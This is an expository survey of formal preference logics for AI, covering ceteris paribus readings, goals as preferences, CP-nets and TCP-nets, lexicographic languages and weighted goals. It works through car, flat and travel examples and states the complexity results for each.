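To handle conditional preferences such as "in an SUV, white over red", Doyle and Wellman compare only outcomes that satisfy a further proposition $r$, here that the car is an SUV, and keep the rest of the definition unchanged. A weak preference that holds for all cars also holds under every restriction. A strict preference may not, because the restriction can remove the only pair in which one car was strictly better.

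### What has to stay equal

The third condition is the hard one, and the literature contains a series of answers to it.

In 1963, von Wright proposed holding fixed every variable that the statement doesn't mention. For "minivans over SUVs" these are the exterior and the interior, which gives the four comparisons. His principle of amplification does this one variable at a time, just as the test on the flat-hunter's preferences split each premise by the feature it didn't mention.

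A weakness of this rule is its dependence on wording. Suppose the buyer says, "I prefer a minivan, red or white, to an SUV, red or white." All the cars are red or white, so the extra words don't change which cars are minivans. But the sentence now mentions colour, so von Wright's rule no longer holds colour fixed, only the interior. Each of the four minivans is therefore preferred to both SUVs with the same interior, which gives eight comparisons instead of four, including t3 over t5.

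Doyle and colleagues hold fixed every variable whose value never affects whether either side of the preference is true. Colour never affects whether a car is a minivan, however the buyer phrases the preference, so the longer sentence yields the same four comparisons as the shorter one. They prove that replacing a sentence with a logically equivalent one never changes the resulting comparisons.

The rule of irrelevant variables is clearly better logic, but it may lose some of what the speaker meant. Someone who bothers to add "red or white" may well mean that she would take a white minivan over a red SUV. Von Wright's rule includes that comparison, more or less by accident. The rule of irrelevant variables drops it, so she needs another way to express it.

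Both rules also take the list of variables as given. Doyle and Wellman drop that assumption by using a function they call a contextual equivalence. It takes the propositions being compared and returns an equivalence relation on the outcomes, which divides them into groups. The agent compares outcomes only within a group. For minivans and SUVs, the groups could be the four matching pairs. The statement ranks no cars if each car is alone in its group, and it has the 16-pair reading again if all eight are in one group.

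The groups don't have to follow the attributes. A designer could count two cars as otherwise equal if they fall in the same price band. The definition leaves this choice entirely to her, and as Bienvenu and colleagues note, Doyle and Wellman give no specific method for making it. Useful inferences need further assumptions, mainly that unrelated propositions concern separate dimensions of the outcomes.

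An equivalence relation also doesn't quite fit Hansson's tables, because "does not differ significantly" isn't transitive. In a long row of tables, each can be a centimetre higher than the last, so neighbouring tables don't differ significantly but the first and last do. Dividing the tables into bands of height would separate some that are nearly identical. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, Hansson's own definition uses similarity instead. It compares an outcome that satisfies one side of the preference with an outcome that satisfies the other when the pair is maximally similar, even if they don't match exactly.

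Maximal similarity helps when no exact match exists. On the market with only large central flats and small suburban ones, it makes "large over small" rank the large central flats first, because that is the closest comparison available. But it produces the same contradiction as the 16-pair reading if the market has only large suburban flats and small central ones. The flat-hunter's preference for large over small then ranks the large suburban flats higher, while her preference for central over suburban ranks the small central ones higher. Exact matching would leave the two kinds unranked.

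### Writing down what stays fixed

Van Benthem and colleagues include what the speaker holds equal in the preference statement itself, instead of looking for a rule to infer it. Each comparison in their logic has a set of formulas and applies only to outcomes that agree on whether each formula is true.

Bienvenu and colleagues build their simpler logic around the same device. Their basic statement is

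$$\alpha \triangleright \beta \;\|\; F,$$

which is true when every outcome that satisfies $\alpha$ beats every outcome that satisfies $\beta$ and agrees with it on $F$. A second symbol stands for "at least as good". Users may join statements with "and", "or" and "not".

With this notation the buyer can choose among the readings. "Minivan $\triangleright$ SUV" yields 16 comparisons if $F$ is empty, eight if it contains only the exterior colour, eight if it contains only the interior, and four if it contains both. She can also choose a different $F$ for each statement. Suppose she fixes nothing for "minivans over SUVs" and only the category for "red over white". The first statement gives 16 comparisons and the second gives eight more, and they don't conflict. Red minivans come first, then white minivans, red SUVs and white SUVs. The four remaining pairs differ only in their interiors, so "dark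 over bright", with category and exterior fixed, completes the ranking. These three statements replace seven primitive comparisons, and category takes priority over colour because the first statement lets both colours vary while the other two fix the category.

The reading that holds nothing fixed can be the right one. In an example from Bienvenu and colleagues, someone with little tolerance for spice may mean exactly that he prefers any meal with a mild curry to any meal with a very hot one. The reading becomes a problem when a language imposes it on every statement.

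A longer example combines preferences that hold other things equal with preferences that apply whatever else differs. A woman is shopping online for an outward flight, a return flight, a night in a hotel and a book, which makes 16 possible baskets. She prefers both flights to neither, and neither to just one. The flights cost so much more than the rest that nothing else can override these preferences. She wants the hotel only if she buys both flights, and would rather not have it otherwise. She wants the book in any case. The flight preferences apply whatever else is in the baskets, the preference against a useless hotel night applies only between baskets with the same flights, and the preference for the book applies only between baskets that are otherwise identical. Together, the five statements rank 104 of the 120 pairs of baskets. The other 16 pairs compare an outward flight alone with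 a return flight alone, and she hasn't said which she prefers.

The logic also has a simple test for what follows from a list of statements joined by "and". Each statement ranks certain pairs of outcomes. One outcome is better than another if a chain of these pairs leads from the first to the second and at least one link is strict. The statements are inconsistent if such a chain leads from an outcome back to itself. For example, "minivans over SUVs" and "red over white", both with nothing held fixed, are inconsistent because together they rank t3 above t5 and t5 above t3.

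Finding the chain can be slow. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that checking consistency, or whether one outcome is preferred to another, is PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. This holds even for the fragment that contains conditional preference networks. The check is quick if no statement holds anything fixed and both sides of each statement are plain lists of attribute values, because a program can then link whole statements together without going through outcomes one at a time. The reading that people more often mean therefore also takes more computation. These are worst-case results, and a short list of statements about cars may be much easier to check.

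A designer can name the fixed formulas without knowing which ones a speaker had in mind. In *New Logical Perspectives on Ceteris Paribus Preference*, Liu also argues that the context of a preference needs more structure than a flat set of formulas.

### Goals as preferences

Some general preference statements give only one side of a comparison. Brafman and Domshlak's example is "I prefer going to a restaurant", which leaves out the alternative. Goals, which AI planning programs traditionally use to specify what a plan should make true, are also one-sided. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) supply the missing side by defining a goal as a proposition whose being true is at least as good as its being false, other things being equal. The goal is strict if its being true is strictly better in at least one case.

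One example is the hungry monkey, a stock character in planning research, whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it has bananas can differ in how long it took to get them, how good they are, whether it slipped on a peel and whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse than many without. The goal means only that the monkey prefers having bananas to not having them when everything else is equal.

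A set of goals then ranks $A$ at least as high as $B$ if the two agree on everything the goals don't cover and $A$ satisfies every goal that $B$ does. Doyle and colleagues prove that goals which share no variables imply nothing beyond this. Ten such goals, with no other attributes, rank 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs of outcomes, or about 11 per cent. As Wellman and Doyle acknowledge, this is a weak basis for choosing a plan, and the agent needs further statements about which goals matter more. It can accept those statements under this reading, whereas under the three-grade reading almost all outcomes are already ranked equal.

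On this definition, the parts of a goal aren't always goals themselves. The skier's goal was the pair of skis and not the left ski, because one ski was worse than none. The same is true of a goal containing "or". Suppose a traveller wants a lift from a friend or a taxi to the station. Either one is better than both, since the second driver would come for nothing, but both is better than neither. "A lift or a taxi" is then a goal, but the lift isn't a goal and neither is the taxi, because each makes things worse when the other is already coming.

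Inferring a combined goal from separate goals is safer than the reverse. If two goals are each plain lists of attribute values and share no variables, Doyle and colleagues prove that having both is a goal and so is having at least one. Doyle and Wellman still see a use for subgoals in planning programs. They observe that the tallest smartest Patagonians need not be the tallest Patagonians or the smartest, but that those two groups are a reasonable place to start looking for them. The program shouldn't treat such a search strategy as information about what its user prefers.

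Whether something is a goal can depend on how the designer describes the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle's example uses three yes-or-no propositions: I am wearing a raincoat, I am out in the rain, and my dog has no fleas. I prefer to wear the raincoat if I am out in the rain and not to wear it otherwise. With these attributes, neither wearing the raincoat nor leaving it off is a goal, as one would expect.

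Suppose we replace "I am out in the rain" with two other attributes, "I am wearing a raincoat and am not in the rain" and "I am not wearing a raincoat and am not in the rain". These describe the same outcomes. But in dry weather, putting on the raincoat changes both new attributes, so other things are no longer equal and we no longer compare those outcomes. Only the rainy cases remain, and the raincoat is better in those, so wearing it becomes a goal. A similar change of attributes for the dry cases would make leaving it off a goal. Wellman and Doyle prove that this is always possible when a proposition is better in some circumstances and worse in others.

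A sensible designer wouldn't choose those attributes, but attributes often come from a database built for another purpose. The paper suggests three fixes. The designer can build the condition into the goal ("I am wearing a raincoat or I am not in the rain"), state the goal only for rainy outcomes, or look for the more basic attribute that explains the preference, in this case being dry.

### Options that overlap, and attributes that move together

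The ceteris paribus definition gives poor results when one option implies the other. Hansson's example compares "working hard and earning a lot of money" with "working hard". The first implies the second, so there are no pairs to compare. The definition then holds trivially in both directions, and Doyle and Wellman's logic ranks the two options as equally good, whatever the worker prefers. For the same reason, it ranks every proposition as equal to a tautology and to a contradiction.

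Hansson's repair gives the natural result, a preference for working hard and earning a lot over working hard without earning a lot. In Bienvenu and colleagues' logic, the person entering the statement has to reword it this way. If she enters a strict preference between the original two options, some outcome satisfies both and would have to be better than itself. Even "ice cream over cake" has to be entered as "ice cream without cake over cake without ice cream".

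Empty comparisons also break transitivity. "I catch a cold" and "I win the lottery" each imply "I catch a cold or win the lottery", so the definition ranks each equal to that disjunction. If preferences between propositions were transitive, catching a cold would then be at least as good as winning the lottery. Doyle and colleagues recover transitivity for simple cases, for instance when each end of the chain is a single attribute value and the propositions share no variables. The ranking of outcomes is always transitive, which is why the test in Bienvenu and colleagues' logic chains comparisons between outcomes. A program that chains the user's sentences directly can reach wrong conclusions.

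Correlated attributes cause a different problem, which is why the large central flats were left unranked. Doyle and Wellman imagine a population with five kinds of people: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. If someone holds that taller is better and thinner is better, then tall and thin is at least as good as tall and trim, and medium and thin is at least as good as medium and trim. But everyone who is short is fat and everyone who is fat is short, so neither statement compares a short, fat person with anyone else, and the combination that is worst on both scales is left unranked.

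Adding an imaginary sixth kind, short and trim, repairs the chain, as adding the small central flat did, but her statements must then hold for people who don't exist. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Doyle and Wellman recommend restricting comparisons to possible outcomes, so that nobody has to rank irrelevant ones. Removing an impossible outcome can break a chain that depends on it, so a designer probably does best to keep such outcomes in the model and exclude them only from the recommendations.

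### Other things being normal

All the readings so far treat an exception as a counterexample, but people often don't. Someone who says he prefers red wine to white may order white with fish without feeling that he has contradicted himself. *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning* (Seligman and Girard, 2011) describes ceteris paribus clauses as a way to allow for such defeaters of a rule.

Van Benthem and colleagues use the wine example to separate two senses of the phrase. If it means "other things being equal", the drinker must prefer red with both meat and fish, so his statement is false. If it means "other things being normal", his statement covers only normal meals. Fish isn't one of them, so the statement is true and doesn't apply to fish. Their example for the equality reading is a preference for a raincoat over an umbrella, which holds both with and without boots, even though an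 umbrella with boots is better than a raincoat without. When a finite list of conditions defines what is normal, the equality reading is roughly a set of normality readings, one for the normal case and one for each alternative to it.

In AI, the normality reading goes back to Craig Boutilier, who in 1993 based preference on the most likely or "normal" situations. Doyle and Wellman were still working out how his approach related to theirs. They thought his better captured how people use preferences as defaults, and that their own could express patterns that hold in every context, not just the likely ones.

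The two readings differ in what the car buyer can consistently say later. With the equality reading, she can still say how she would trade category against colour. But if she adds that she would rather have an SUV in the mountains, she contradicts herself, unless she limited her first statement to other places. With the normality reading, she can mention the mountains at any time, but the agent has to know which circumstances are normal, and the logic doesn't specify them. Van Benthem and colleagues leave that to whoever builds the model, and note that the normal conditions may be infinite in number or partly unknown. The usual solution is to add a second ranking, of situations by how normal they are, with rules that let the agent withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. The agent can then be wrong about what the buyer prefers because it is wrong about what is normal, for example if it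 doesn't know that she lives in the Alps.

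## Stating conditional preferences as a network

When other things are held equal, a statement about one attribute ranks only pairs of outcomes that differ in nothing else. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, arranges a set of these statements as a graph, whose shape largely determines how quickly a program can answer questions about them. CP-nets date from 1999, and Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) set out the theory in *CP-nets*.

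### Which preferences depend on which attributes

Divide the attributes into two groups, $X$ and $Y$. The group $X$ is preferentially independent of $Y$ if the ranking of its values stays the same whatever values $Y$ takes. In symbols, for all values $x_1, x_2$ of $X$ and $y_1, y_2$ of $Y$,

$$x_1 y_1 \succcurlyeq x_2 y_1 \iff x_1 y_2 \succcurlyeq x_2 y_2.$$

If a buyer prefers every minivan to the SUV that matches it in colour, her preference over categories is independent of colour. The reverse need not hold, because her preference between red and white can still depend on the category.

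Full independence is a strong condition, so CP-nets use a weaker one. With a third group $Z$, the group $X$ is conditionally preferentially independent of $Y$ given $Z$ if, for every fixed value $z$,

$$x_1 y_1 z \succcurlyeq x_2 y_1 z \iff x_1 y_2 z \succcurlyeq x_2 y_2 z.$$

In an example from Brafman and Domshlak, a used-car buyer's preference over brands is independent of mileage given the mechanic's report. This would make sense if she cared about mileage only as a sign of wear, which the report describes directly.

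### Five statements about cars

Suppose the car buyer says:

1. I prefer minivans to SUVs.
2. In minivans, I prefer red to white.
3. In SUVs, I prefer white to red.
4. In red cars, I prefer a bright interior to a dark one.
5. In white cars, I prefer a dark interior to a bright one.

To build the network, the program creates a node for each attribute. It then draws an arrow to each attribute from its parents, which are the attributes that her preference over it depends on. Her preference over exteriors depends on the category, and her preference over interiors depends on the exterior, so the graph is the chain category → exterior → interior. Finally, the program gives each node a table with a row for every combination of its parents' values.

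| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Category | none | minivan over SUV |
| Exterior | minivan | red over white |
| Exterior | SUV | white over red |
| Interior | red exterior | bright over dark |
| Interior | white exterior | dark over bright |

The graph has no arrow from category to interior, so the program treats the buyer's taste in interiors as independent of category once the exterior is fixed, although she never said it was. Brafman and Domshlak recommend assuming independence wherever possible, which keeps the tables short, since an attribute with $k$ yes-or-no parents needs $2^k$ rows. But if she was thinking only of minivans when she made her fifth statement, the program will be wrong about white SUVs and unable to detect the error.

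### From the tables to an order

Each row ranks the pairs of cars that meet its condition and differ only in that row's attribute:

- Minivans over SUVs: t1 over t5, t2 over t6, t3 over t7, t4 over t8.
- Red over white in minivans: t1 over t3, t2 over t4.
- White over red in SUVs: t7 over t5, t8 over t6.
- Bright over dark in red cars: t1 over t2, t5 over t6.
- Dark over bright in white cars: t4 over t3, t8 over t7.

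These 12 comparisons cover every pair of cars that differ in exactly one attribute. Transitivity then gives

$$t1 \succ t2 \succ t4 \succ \{t3, t8\} \succ t7 \succ t5 \succ t6,$$

which ranks 27 of the 28 pairs. The remaining pair is t3, the white minivan with a bright interior, and t8, the white SUV with a dark interior. Boutilier and colleagues call a change that improves one attribute, according to its table, an improving flip. From t8 the only improving flip leads to t4, and from there to t2 and t1, so no series of improvements gets from t8 to t3. None gets from t3 to t8 either.

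A network implies that one outcome is better than another if the first ranks higher in every complete ranking that agrees with all the tables. Two rankings agree with the buyer's tables, and they differ only in the order of t3 and t8. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a network without cycles implies that one outcome is better than another exactly when a series of improving flips leads from the second to the first.

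The buyer's five statements, some of them conditional, rank more pairs than unconditional preferences would, because a parent implicitly takes priority over its children. If she had an unconditional preference for each attribute, such as minivans, red and bright, her three statements would rank only 19 of the 28 pairs. The priority shows when she chooses between t2, a red minivan with a dark interior, and t4, a white minivan with a dark interior. In t2 the exterior is right and the interior is wrong for it, while in t4 the reverse is true. Her second statement applies to minivans with dark interiors as well as bright ones, so she prefers t2, and the exterior therefore matters more than the interior.

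The buyer may not have realised she was setting a priority. If she finds dark interiors in red cars hideous, she might prefer t4, which would mean her second statement was too general. It would be worth showing her this pair before relying on the network.

The network doesn't determine whether one fault in a parent is worse than two faults further down. For example, it doesn't rank the SUV t8, which has the wrong category but is otherwise as she likes it, against the minivan t3, which has the wrong exterior and the wrong interior.

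### Finding the best outcome

The program finds the best car by going through the attributes, parents before children, and giving each its preferred value. The category has no parents, so the program chooses a minivan. For a minivan it chooses red, and for a red car it chooses a bright interior, which gives t1. The work grows linearly with the number of attributes.

This works because the program could start from any car. Setting the category to minivan either improves the car or leaves it unchanged. The car may then have the wrong exterior for its category, but the program sets the exterior next, and then the interior. Since no step makes the car worse and every starting point leads to t1, t1 is better than all other cars.

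The same procedure works if some attributes are already fixed. If the dealer has only white cars, the program sets the exterior to white and chooses the rest, which gives t4. If the dealer has only SUVs, the result is t8.

Boutilier and colleagues describe a system for presenting medical records that uses this procedure. In their example, a record has six components, including a CT image, X-rays from two different years and a doctor's notes. The system can show, hide, summarise or enlarge them in 432 combinations. The doctor who writes the record states her preferences in six tables instead of ranking every combination. At first the system hides the CT image and the notes and shows a processed version of the newer X-ray. When a reader changes the display, the system treats that choice as fixed and goes through the tables once more. For example, if the reader enlarges part of the CT image,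 the system shows the newer X-ray unprocessed and adds a summary of the notes.

### Comparing two outcomes

Deciding whether one given car must be better than another is harder, because the program has to find a series of improving flips, and the series may involve attributes on which the two cars agree. Take t5, a red SUV with a bright interior, and t2, a red minivan with a dark interior. Both are red, but the program can get from t5 to t2 only by changing the exterior to white and back again:

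$$t5 \to t7 \to t8 \to t4 \to t2.$$

It has to pass through white because the buyer prefers dark interiors only in white cars. If it starts by changing the SUV to a minivan, it arrives at t1, the best car, and can't improve any further.

When every attribute has at most one parent, the program can avoid such dead ends by always changing the lowest attribute it can improve, and setting aside attributes at the bottom once they have the right value. For yes-or-no attributes, Boutilier and colleagues prove that this method never has to backtrack and that no attribute changes more than $n$ times, where $n$ is the number of attributes. The series therefore has at most $n^2$ steps.

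When a variable has two parents, the order of changes can matter. In another of their examples, a man prefers black to white for both his jacket and his trousers. He wants a red shirt if they match and a white shirt if they don't. He starts with a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and the program must determine whether a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt would be better. Changing the jacket and then the shirt proves that it would. But if the program changes the trousers first, it can't change them back, and it has to start again.

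The computational difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. In the table, "NP-complete" means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. "NP-hard" means at least that difficult. The results are for $n$ yes-or-no attributes.

| Shape of the network | Must A be better than B? | Which of A and B may go first? |
|---|---|---|
| Directed tree | about $n^2$ steps | about $n$ steps |
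| No loops even if arrow directions are ignored, at most $k$ parents each | about $2^{2k}n^{2k+3}$ steps | about $n$ steps |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete | about $n$ steps |
| Any acyclic network | NP-hard | about $n$ steps |
| Any network | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard |

Even the second row can require a lot of computation. With 20 attributes and two parents each, the formula gives about 20 billion steps. Brafman and Domshlak list comparison in acyclic networks as NP-complete, but Boutilier and colleagues prove this only when the number of paths between any two attributes is limited, and leave the general case open. Without limits on the number of parents, the shortest series of improvements can be exponentially long, so even checking a proposed answer might take too long. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and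 Malizia, 2018) also restricts its acyclic networks to "polynomially connected" ones. Brafman and Domshlak list only "Catastrophe" as the difficulty of comparison when attributes have more than two values.

The last row comes from Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*. A row of a preference table works like an action in a planning problem, because it lets the program change an attribute if the parents have certain values. Asking whether one outcome is better than another is then like asking whether a plan leads from a starting state to a goal. Goldsmith and colleagues show that a class of planning problems already known to be PSPACE-complete can be translated into networks, so comparing outcomes in networks is just as hard.

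### Sorting without comparing

The table's right-hand column is for the weaker task of putting two cars in an order the buyer's statements allow. For this, the program needs to know only that the statements don't imply the opposite order. It looks for an attribute on which the cars differ while agreeing on all that attribute's ancestors (its parents, their parents and so on). If one car has the better value for that attribute, it may go first. For t3 and t8 the attribute is the category, so the minivan t3 may go first.

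Boutilier and colleagues prove that this method always finds an allowed order for a pair, and that a program can use it to sort a whole list consistently. The 2,707 cameras on a shopping site make 3,662,571 pairs, and the program needs only one quick pass through the attributes to order each pair. The camera at the top of the sorted list is a safe recommendation in the sense that no other camera on the list is provably better.

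The method doesn't show that t8 could equally well have gone first. That is harmless in a product list, but an agent about to trade in the buyer's current car needs the full comparison to know that the new one is really better.

### Turning the network into numbers

A program that has to make many comparisons can compile the network into a value function once and then add up numbers. Brafman, Domshlak and Kogan (2012), in *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences*, prove that every acyclic CP-net has a value function with one table for each attribute together with its parents. For the cars this means

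$$V = V_1(\text{category}) + V_2(\text{category}, \text{exterior}) + V_3(\text{exterior}, \text{interior}).$$

The tables have ten entries to solve for. "Minivans over SUVs" requires, for each exterior colour $e$,

$$V_1(\text{minivan}) + V_2(\text{minivan}, e) > V_1(\text{SUV}) + V_2(\text{SUV}, e).$$

This gives two inequalities, because the interior adds the same number to both sides and cancels out. The exterior statements give four more and the interior statements two, for a total of eight. The solution below uses the numbers from Brafman and Domshlak's slides, with one entry lowered by a point to fit the fifth statement.

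| Table | Entries |
|---|---|
| $V_1$ | minivan 20, SUV 5 |
| $V_2$ | red minivan 20, white minivan 17, white SUV 20, red SUV 17 |
| $V_3$ | red and bright 6, red and dark 5, white and dark 6, white and bright 5 |

The scores are 46 for t1, 45 for t2, 43 for t4, 42 for t3, 31 for t8, 30 for t7, 28 for t5 and 27 for t6. This order agrees with all 27 ranked pairs. The scores also show why parents take priority. A minivan's 15-point lead in $V_1$ must exceed anything it could lose in $V_2$, and a 3-point difference in $V_2$ must exceed the 1-point difference in $V_3$.

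The function also ranks t3 above t8 by 11 points, but that order is arbitrary, because another solution to the eight inequalities could reverse it.

Compilation is fast if the network is sparse, because the number of inequalities grows exponentially with the size of an attribute's neighbourhood (the attribute, its parents, its children and its children's other parents). If that size is bounded, the whole computation takes polynomial time. The proof that a solution always exists builds on *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), which approximates networks with soft constraints, which an outcome may violate for a penalty.

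The guarantee no longer holds if the user adds primitive comparisons to an acyclic network. Suppose a flat-hunter likes a balcony, a garage and a central location, each independently of the others. Her network has no arrows, so the function adds up three numbers, one for each feature. She then adds that in the centre she prefers a flat with only a balcony to one with only a garage, and that in the suburbs she prefers the reverse. Her preferences are consistent, but the first comparison requires the balcony to be worth more than the garage and the second requires it to be worth less. No sum of three separate numbers can satisfy both. The program needs a larger table, for instance one in which the value of a balcony depends on the location, although her network has no arrow between the two.

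Brafman and colleagues tested compilation on real flights between New York and Boston. The program compiled a user's statements and displayed the ten flights with the highest scores, and the user picked the best one. Each choice added nine inequalities, and the program solved the system again. It ranked the right flight first immediately in 73 per cent of cases and within three rounds in 89 per cent. With incomplete tables, it did so within three rounds in 76 per cent of cases. Additive functions, which ignore conditions, took many more rounds.

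However, the users were simulated, and each had a random value function with exactly the structure the program assumed. The test shows how much additive functions lose when preferences are conditional, but not how often real travellers have preferences that fit the network they describe.

### Cycles and ties

A network has a cycle if two preferences depend on each other. Goldsmith and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. These preferences are consistent, because meat with red and fish with white are both better than the two mismatched dinners, and neither is better than the other. No acyclic network can express them, because one attribute would have to come first, and its table would favour meat or fish whatever the wine, or red or white whatever the dish.

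Other cycles are contradictory. Suppose someone wants his trousers to match his jacket but his jacket to contrast with his trousers. If both are black, changing to a white jacket is an improvement. Changing to white trousers is then an improvement, followed by a black jacket and then black trousers. He is back where he started, so his preferences imply that each outfit is better than itself. Each row of each table is sensible on its own, so he could easily miss the problem.

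Acyclic networks with complete tables and no ties are always consistent, so the program doesn't need to check them. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking consistency is PSPACE-complete when networks may have cycles. Checking that no single change improves a given outcome is still easy, but deciding whether any such outcome exists is NP-complete if the tables may also have gaps.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much cycles matter. Boutilier and colleagues struggled to think of natural cyclic networks in several domains, because a cycle makes all its attributes equally important, which is usually not true of preferences. They suggest merging the attributes in a cycle, for instance into a single attribute "main course and wine" with four values. Goldsmith and colleagues consider acyclic networks too restrictive even for simple choices like the diner's. Merging seems the better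 option for a cycle of two attributes, although the merged attribute has more than two values, so the fast comparison methods no longer apply. But if the display of each component on a web page depends on its neighbours, merging could put most of the page into one enormous table.

Ties can cause contradictions even in a network without cycles. Suppose a buyer has no preference between minivans and SUVs, but likes minivans red and SUVs white. Then a red minivan is better than a white minivan, which is as good as a white SUV, which is better than a red SUV, which is as good as the red minivan. Her preferences are reasonable, but "no preference between minivans and SUVs" applies even when the colour suits one and not the other. She can avoid the contradiction by ranking the four combinations of category and colour directly.

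### Saying that one attribute matters more

A CP-net most often fails to rank two outcomes when they trade off attributes that don't depend on each other. A network without arrows is equivalent to a list of separate goals, and with ten goals it ranks only about 11 per cent of the pairs of outcomes. If a traveller prefers short journeys and a certain airline, a CP-net can't rank a short flight with another airline against a long flight with the one she prefers. She also can't state in a CP-net that the length of the journey matters more.

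Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, add such statements to form TCP-nets, or tradeoffs-enhanced CP-nets. Suppose neither attribute's preference depends on the other, given the remaining attributes. Then $X$ is more important than $Y$ if, whenever $x_1$ is better than $x_2$ given the values $w$ of the remaining attributes,

$$x_1 y_a w \succ x_2 y_b w$$

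for all values $y_a$ and $y_b$. In other words, any improvement in $X$ makes up for any loss in $Y$. A second kind of arrow records this. A third kind of link, without a direction, has its own table and records importance that depends on other attributes, as when journey length matters more than the airline only if the traveller has to give a talk the next day.

The car buyer can now rank the last of the 28 pairs by adding that category matters more than interior, which puts t3 above t8. Saying instead that interior matters more causes a contradiction, because it ranks the red SUV with a bright interior, t5, above the red minivan with a dark interior, t2, and her five statements already imply the reverse. She can still put t8 above t3 by stating that interior matters more only in white cars. Her statements remain consistent, but the network is no longer in the acyclic class that guarantees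 consistency, so the program has to check for it.

An importance statement also has extreme consequences when attributes have many values. If price matters more than journey length, saving one dollar outweighs ten extra hours of travel. The definition works better with a few broad price bands than with exact prices.

TCP-nets add little work to compilation as long as importance is unconditional. Brafman and colleagues prove in their flight-booking paper that the tables stay the same size and the program only has more inequalities to solve. When importance is conditional, the tables must also include the attributes it depends on. Comparing two outcomes remains PSPACE-complete in general.

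Since TCP-nets compare attributes in pairs, they can't express every priority. If safety matters more than comfort and also more than price, it doesn't follow that a safe car is better than an unsafe one that is both more comfortable and cheaper. Nic Wilson's 2004 language, often called CP-theories, handles this by letting a statement list the attributes that may vary freely. The statement "safe over unsafe, whatever the comfort and price" covers this case. For the car buyer, "minivans over SUVs, whatever the interior" would put t3 above t8. Goldsmith and colleagues show that their hardness results extend to this language, so the added flexibility doesn't make comparison easier.

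Lexicographic languages need less computation to compare outcomes because they assume more about the user. A lexicographic order ranks the attributes by importance and compares two outcomes on the first attribute where they differ, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter where they differ. The user doesn't have to give the order of importance. Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, treat a conclusion as justified if it holds in every lexicographic order that agrees with the user's statements. These can be comparisons between complete outcomes or general statements that either hold other attributes equal or let them vary. A program can check whether the statements are consistent and draw conclusions from them in polynomial time.

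The assumption also leads to conclusions that a CP-net would not. Suppose a traveller prefers a KLM day flight in economy to a KLM night flight in business class. She also finds that night flight at least as good as a day flight in economy with another airline, LAN. In any lexicographic order that fits both comparisons, the airline matters most, followed by either a preference for day over night or a preference for economy over business. The program can therefore infer that she also prefers a LAN day flight in economy to a LAN night flight in business class.

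The inference depends on the assumption that she never trades attributes off against each other. Many travellers would change airlines for a large enough discount, which no lexicographic order with the airline first allows. Standard lexicographic orders also use one fixed ranking of each attribute's values. The car buyer prefers red for minivans but white for SUVs, so a program that assumed such an order would reject her second and third statements as inconsistent. The program would need a conditional lexicographic model, in which the ranking of colours can depend on the category.

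## Stating preferences as weighted or ranked goals, and measuring the length saved

A traveller who would switch airlines for a large enough discount needs a language that can express how much each thing matters to her. Weighted goals can do this. A weighted goal is a logical formula with a number attached, and an outcome's utility is the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of it. If $G$ is a set of goals, each with a formula $\varphi$ and a weight $w$, the utility of an outcome $M$ is

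$$u_G(M) = \sum \{\, w : (\varphi, w) \in G \text{ and } \varphi \text{ is true of } M \,\}.$$

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) lists weighted goals and auction bidding languages among the compact languages for stating what a bundle of goods is worth to someone.

The car buyer's five conditional statements fit into three weighted goals:

- the car is a minivan: 15 points;
- it is a red minivan or a white SUV: 3 points;
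- it is red with a bright interior or white with a dark one: 1 point.

The cars then score 19 (t1), 18 (t2), 16 (t4), 15 (t3), 4 (t8), 3 (t7), 1 (t5) and 0 (t6). This is the same order the compiled value function gave, with every score 27 points lower. The buyer can now add a trade-off that her network could not express. If a price under $10,000 is worth 12 points, a cheap t8 scores 16 and beats an expensive t3.

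*Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) suggests that people describe what they want as goals at least as often as utilities, so a program could accept goals and compile them into a utility function. One difficulty it raises is how goals combine. If $A$ and $B$ are both goals, having both is usually desirable too, unless there is a specific reason against it. Weighted goals handle this simply, because the weights of $A$ and $B$ add up unless a further goal, "$A$ and $B$", corrects the total.

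### Adding the weights or taking the largest

*Preference Modeling by Weighted Goals with Max Aggregation* (Uckelman and Endriss, 2008) studies languages in which an outcome's utility is the largest weight among the goals it satisfies, rather than the sum of those weights. Suppose a traveller would pay 100 dollars for a room in one hotel, 80 for one in a second and 60 for one in a third, all for the same night. Booking all three is worth 100 dollars to her, not 240. Some auctions already work this way by allowing XOR bids, in which a bidder names prices for several bundles of goods and the auctioneer accepts at most one of them.

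Taking the maximum suits the car buyer badly. All four minivans would get 15, and her other two goals would matter only for SUVs.

The designer also has to choose between rewarding satisfied goals and penalising violated ones. If the program adds up the weights, both methods rank the outcomes the same way, because an outcome's reward and penalty always add up to the same total, 19 in the car buyer's case. The rankings differ if the program uses only the most important goal satisfied or violated. Ranking by the most important goal satisfied makes the minivans tie. Ranking by the most important goal violated makes the SUVs tie instead, and puts t1 ahead of t2, which comes ahead of t3 and t4.

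### Computing the weights from the smallest set upward

When the attributes are yes-or-no, sums of weighted goals can state every utility function, and the formulas need no logical word except "and". To prove this, take one goal for each set $X$ of attributes, whose formula is true when everything in $X$ is true. The formula for the empty set is always true, so its weight is a constant. Then compute the weights from the smallest set upward:

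$$w(\emptyset) = u(\emptyset), \qquad w(X) = u(X) - \sum_{Y \subsetneq X} w(Y).$$

This works because the outcome in which exactly the attributes in $X$ are true satisfies the goals for $X$ and its subsets, and no others. The subsets already have their weights, so $w(X)$ only has to supply the difference.

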